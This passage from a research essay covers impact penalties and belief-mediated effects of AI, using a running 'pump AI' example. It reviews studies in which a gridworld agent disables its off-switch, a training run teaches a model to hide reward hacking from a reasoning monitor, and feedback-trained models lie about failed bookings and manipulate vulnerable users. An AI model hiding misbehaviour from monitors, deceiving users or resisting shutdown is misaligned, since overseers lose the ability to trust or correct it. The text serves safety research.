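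Hardt and colleagues also proved that a firm with little performative power can't improve its predictions much by steering people. In their model, competition reduces a firm's power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. A town's only pump AI has no competitor to reduce its power in this way.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower bound for online search. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. The top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it received 24%. Swapping it with the third reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages where Google naturally showed a shopping box, the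 combination of moving the top result down one place and adding boxes and advertisements reduced its clicks by 66%.

The volunteers knew they were in a study, so the researchers discarded each person's clicks from the first four days, when that awareness was likely to be strongest. The extension worked in about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from an initial test gave no sign that users noticed the changes. The researchers kept the changes small partly because the European Commission had stopped a similar experiment on Bing after a week, when users reacted to worse results.

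This approach doesn't require a theory of why people click. Trust in Google, habit and the relevance of the results all contribute to the 19-point drop, and the approach can't show how much came from trust. A designer who wants to count all reactions to the AI could use such a measure, but one who wants to exclude effects that come through belief would still need mediation analysis.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that rearranging one search doesn't affect what people do in another. That is reasonable for small changes to search results, but less so for an AI's reputation, because people talk about an AI. If the designer shows an exaggerated log to half of the councils in a region, the others will soon hear about it, and the difference between the groups will shrink even though the log has affected everyone. Randomising whole regions would help, but it would require far more towns.

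### Share prices as evidence of existence effects

Nobody can randomise whether a whole society learns that an AI exists. Share prices offer a rough substitute for such an experiment because investors react quickly to news. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, which was then a one-day record.

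Economists usually analyse such cases with an event study, which compares the price change with the change they would have expected without the news. The Nasdaq index fell by about 3% that Monday. If Nvidia normally falls twice as far as the index, they would have expected it to fall 6% and would attribute the other 11 points to the news. But the index fell largely because of the same news, so subtracting the 6% removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

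It is also unclear which news investors reacted to. They learned that a capable new model existed, that it was much cheaper to use than its American rivals, that anyone could download it, and that a Chinese company had built it despite American restrictions on advanced chips. People who sold Nvidia shares were probably thinking less about what R1 could do than about how many chips future models would need. Some software companies' shares rose the same day, which fits that explanation, since cheap models help the firms that use them. An equally capable model from an American company at the usual price might have lowered Nvidia's shares much less, or even raised them.

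The timing adds to the uncertainty because the event has no clear date. DeepSeek had published the low training cost of an earlier model in December 2024, and R1 had been available for a week before the fall. The market apparently reacted when enough investors took notice, which is consistent with an existence effect. The loss in Nvidia's value also reflects what investors expected the company to earn, so it doesn't measure how much the model changed the world.

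### What a designer could know before deployment

Before deploying the pump AI, a designer could use randomised trials to estimate how different notices and log entries change people's beliefs about it and their choices in a test. Solomon's four groups would show how much of the change came from asking the questions. A pilot in several regions could give a lower bound on the AI's power to change behaviour. The designer should keep these trials away from the town, because participants will know about the AI afterwards.

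The effects of a whole region learning that the AI exists will show up only after deployment, as will most slow effects, such as a council changing its staffing the following year. Even then, the designer will see only what happened with the AI and will have to estimate what would have happened without it.

More data alone won't show how much of the total effect passed through belief, because that also depends on an assumption nobody can check. The designer may have to work with a range, and whether it is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose the estimate for the open repair is between 20 and 40. If the penalty counts every change in belief and μ is 1, the secret repair scores better than the open one whenever the belief-mediated effects exceed 3, so the designer can be confident that the AI would do better by hiding the repair. If hiding is impossible, the range is too wide to be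 useful, because it includes 26.75, above which no value of μ would lead the AI to choose the open repair.

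## How trained systems behave when effects on people are penalised or left free

The pump example shows which repair earns the best score, but not what a trained system would do. The predicted behaviour is hiding if the penalty counts changes in people's beliefs, and manipulation if it doesn't. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, first in very small simulated worlds and later with language models.

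### Small worlds with nobody to persuade

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared impact penalties in gridworlds, simulated rooms made up of a few squares. They combined three baselines with several measures of change. For each combination they tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that worked best, so any combination that failed did so at all eight weights.

In the sushi restaurant, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it could get there in the same number of steps whether or not it took the customer's dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 was perfect. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both lowered the score to 0, because the agents learned to remove the dish. Both choices earned the same task reward, so even a small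 penalty could decide between them, as it does between an open and a secret repair that are both worth 10 points. With either of the inaction baselines, the agents left the dish alone.

The agent earned 50 points for lifting the vase off the conveyor belt and then had time left over. Under the plain inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty led it to offset the rescue by putting the vase back after collecting the points. Two versions reliably avoided this because they penalised only irreversible changes, and lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset. The eighth gave mixed results. All eight versions worked with the stepwise baseline. Offsetting is the closest thing to a cover-up in these worlds, and it supports one argument for leaving awareness out of the penalty, since an agent has no reason to cancel an effect that the penalty doesn't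 count.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner's group ran similar tests on AUP in five gridworlds. With the stepwise baseline, AUP passed all five. It didn't undo its own rescue, and it let a moving pallet continue, whereas AUP with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. It also left its off-switch working. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline, but warned that penalising gains as well as losses can stop an agent from making changes people want.

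Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP produced cautious and effective behaviour even when its auxiliary goals were random. This is some evidence that a penalty can prevent physical side effects without much information about human values.

None of these worlds contains a person with beliefs about the agent. The customer eats whatever dish arrives, and the human in another of Turner's worlds is only someone the agent might bump into. The off-switch ends the run unless the agent disables it, and nobody decides whether to press it based on what the agent did. An agent in such a world can't hide from anyone or win anyone's trust. The person in Klassen and colleagues' kitchen has beliefs, but only about cupboards and food.

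### Penalties and side-effect tests for language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies an AUP-style penalty to language models playing text adventures. In these games the player chooses among about five actions at each step, and some choices involve lying to other characters, stealing from them or betraying them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each action for how well it served the player's aims. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated the action on harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty was

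Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is one overseer's rating of action a in situation s, and a₀ is the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The system chose the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is Sonnet's score and λ corresponds to μ. After every step it adjusted λ to keep violations near a target rate. With a target of 10%, each violation raised λ by 0.09 and each step without one lowered it by 0.01, so λ stayed steady on average when one step in ten was a violation.

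In one of the games, ten runs of 100 steps each gave these averages:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate penalty removed about 40% of the violations without clearly reducing reward, though a stricter one reduced it substantially. Since one of the overseers rated honesty, this is a rough test of penalising deception. But the violation rate includes many offences besides lying, and the overseers rated actions without checking what any character came to believe. Sonnet was also not trained under the penalty. The system only chose among actions that the game offered, so Sonnet had no opportunity to learn how to avoid the overseers' attention.

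Side effects are common when language models work without a penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets to 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with what the model did. In 15.2% of runs, the model made at least one unauthorised change. In a typical case, the user asks the model to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject, and the model forwards one without asking. Models made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous, compared with 8.4% where it was unambiguous.

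About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had an effect outside the organisation, such as an email to an outsider. These runs may well have changed what somebody believed, but the program recorded only which item the model changed, which fields it edited and whether the change reached an outsider. It didn't assess the wording, so if a user authorised a reply to a customer and the model filled it with boasts about its own work, the boasts would not count as a side effect. A penalty based on this test would in practice leave beliefs out, except where the AI sent a message without permission.

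The researchers also told some models to confirm before making changes. In three models, this reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% and the share of completed tasks by 13–17 percentage points. The instruction may have prevented some useful work along with the side effects, as happens with the pump AI when μ is too high.

### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

The closest evidence on hiding comes from a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The run penalised reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly. The penalty also mistakenly covered the reasoning that the model wrote out while working. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

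A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with reward hacking. Over the same period, features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the drop in mentions.

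If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would become 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would rise from roughly 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would fall only from roughly 89 to 80. So the drop in suspicious words probably makes the model look much more reformed than it was. A monitor that searched the reasoning for those words would have reported a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

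In the pump example, this is like penalising the AI for any log entry that mentions a shortcut. Leaving out the entry is easier than giving up the shortcut, so training favours the omission. Other researchers have found that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning its misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

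This is only an analogy for a penalty on belief change. The penalty fell on what the model wrote, not on what people came to believe, and the model could avoid it without misleading any particular person. Training may have made certain words less likely without giving the model anything like an aim to conceal. A penalty on beliefs would also be harder to learn from, because words in the reasoning affect the score directly, whereas a town's reaction to a repair depends on who hears about it and may come months later. Hiding could therefore develop more slowly, or not at all if the AI can't tell which of its actions caused the reaction.

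The effect may also vary between models. According to Cheng, Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with less control might be less able to take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Training on users' approval

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their co-workers tested manipulation more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to get a thumbs up from users, who were simulated by other language models. Nothing in the training penalised effects on those users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to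 behave safely.

One of the four settings closely resembles the pump station. A user asks the model to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the tool and tends to give a poor rating if the model admits the error. Over several rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Other times it kept asking questions as though it had never tried to book.

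The lie gives the user a false belief about what the AI did, and that belief raises the AI's rating. The promoted repair gets its 2 points for trust in the same way. The lie also closely resembles the secret repair, because the model conceals what happened. An AI can therefore learn to hide what it did even without an impact penalty, if someone's opinion of its work affects its reward. Those who favour leaving beliefs out are only partly right that this removes the reward for concealment, because it removes just the part that comes from the penalty.

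In the other settings, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, to play down the risks when users were undecided about something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model could discover it only by chance, through slightly worse replies that got better ratings. Similar changes appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

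The next experiment used more realistic simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, most users now rewarded good advice, and only a few rewarded encouragement of their bad habits. Even when those few were 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved badly with them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This would barely change an average over all users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training.

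Two remedies worked poorly. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even at 75% of the data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second used another language model to discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. A penalty for planted falsehoods could have a similar effect at the pumping station, where the AI could stop lying about its record but still tell the council only about its best repairs.

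The researchers also read the reasoning of a model trained in the therapy setting. The model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. A designer who relied on an AI's stated motives to spot manipulation would have missed most of these cases. This favours testing intent by removing the supposed payoff and observing how the behaviour changes.

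These results all depend on simulated users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They describe one setting, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, as unrealistic. The models are small and date from 2024. The paper cites a study with human participants by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead evaluators about whether its answers are correct. That study covered factual questions and code, so it supports the general mechanism better than it supports the more extreme behaviour.

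### An experiment on the question itself

The evidence for manipulation is stronger than the evidence for hiding. Language models learned to mislead simulated users when approval depended on what those users believed, even though nobody instructed the models to deceive. On hiding, Google's accident shows that penalising a visible sign of misbehaviour can remove the sign without stopping the misbehaviour. It doesn't show that a model would learn to avoid attention if the penalty depended on people's reactions.

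Researchers could test this by giving the same language-model agent the same job under different scoring rules. The agent would maintain a simulated waterworks, with tools for repairs, a log it can edit and a monthly report to the council. Other language models, playing the councillors and the neighbouring towns, would read the log and the report, then decide whether to buy a system, dismiss a contractor or give the agent a second pump.

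A simulation makes it possible to separate effects through belief, which is so hard in a real town. The researchers would run the town three times from the same starting point:

1. The agent stands idle.
2. The agent acts, and people learn whatever its actions reveal.
3. The agent acts, but people keep the beliefs about it that they formed in the first run.

The difference between the first and second runs gives the total effect, and the difference between the first and third gives the direct effect. The third run needs a cover story for the working pump, such as a visiting mechanic. That story might have its own effects, so the researchers should try several.

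The pump example gives a prediction for each rule. The table sets μ at 0.2, low enough that honest work scores above doing nothing, which scores 0 under every rule. It also rests on the assumptions that selected truths spread as widely as a boast and that a pressure limit makes the reckless repair impossible.

| Scoring rule | Open repair | Secret repair | Boast | Selected truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
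| No penalty | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Effects through belief counted | 3.6 | 9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Effects through belief excluded | 9.6 | 9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Beliefs held constant | 9.6 | 9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Excluded, with 20 points off per falsehood | 9.6 | −11 | −8.6 | 11.4 |

Agents trained without a penalty are an essential comparison, because the booking assistant hid its failures even without a penalty. Counting beliefs encourages hiding only if agents trained to count them hide more often than agents trained without a penalty. The gaps in the fourth row may be too small to affect what the agents learn, so the researchers would probably have to widen them by penalising publicity more heavily.

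They could also vary the chance, p, that an auditor discovers a falsified log. If discovery would add 90 to the belief-mediated effects, the secret repair scores 9 − 18p when beliefs count, which is higher than the open repair's score only when p is below 30%. Raising p past 30% should make an agent more open if it has learned to respond to the penalty, but not if it has only picked up a habit of writing short logs.

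For every run, the researchers would note whether the agent reported its repairs and failures without being asked, and whether each statement matched the simulator's record. They would compare the repairs it chose to mention with a random selection of its repairs. They would also ask copies of the simulated councillors how often they think the agent's repairs fail, and compare the answers with the true rate. Using copies keeps the question from changing the original councillors' beliefs. The comparison with the true rate matters most for the agents trained with beliefs held constant, because they may leave misunderstandings uncorrected.

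None of these records should affect the agent's reward, except the falsehoods that the last rule penalises. Otherwise the researchers might repeat Google's accident and train the agent to look honest on their own measures. They should also include a few unusually trusting councils and report their results separately, since an average could hide an agent that deceives only those councils.

If the simulated councils gave clear results, the researchers could stop training the agents and show their logs and reports to volunteers acting as councillors. The volunteers would estimate how reliable each agent was and decide whether to give it a second pump. Since the agents would no longer be learning, they could not adapt to the volunteers' weaknesses. Afterwards, the researchers could tell the volunteers each agent's true record.
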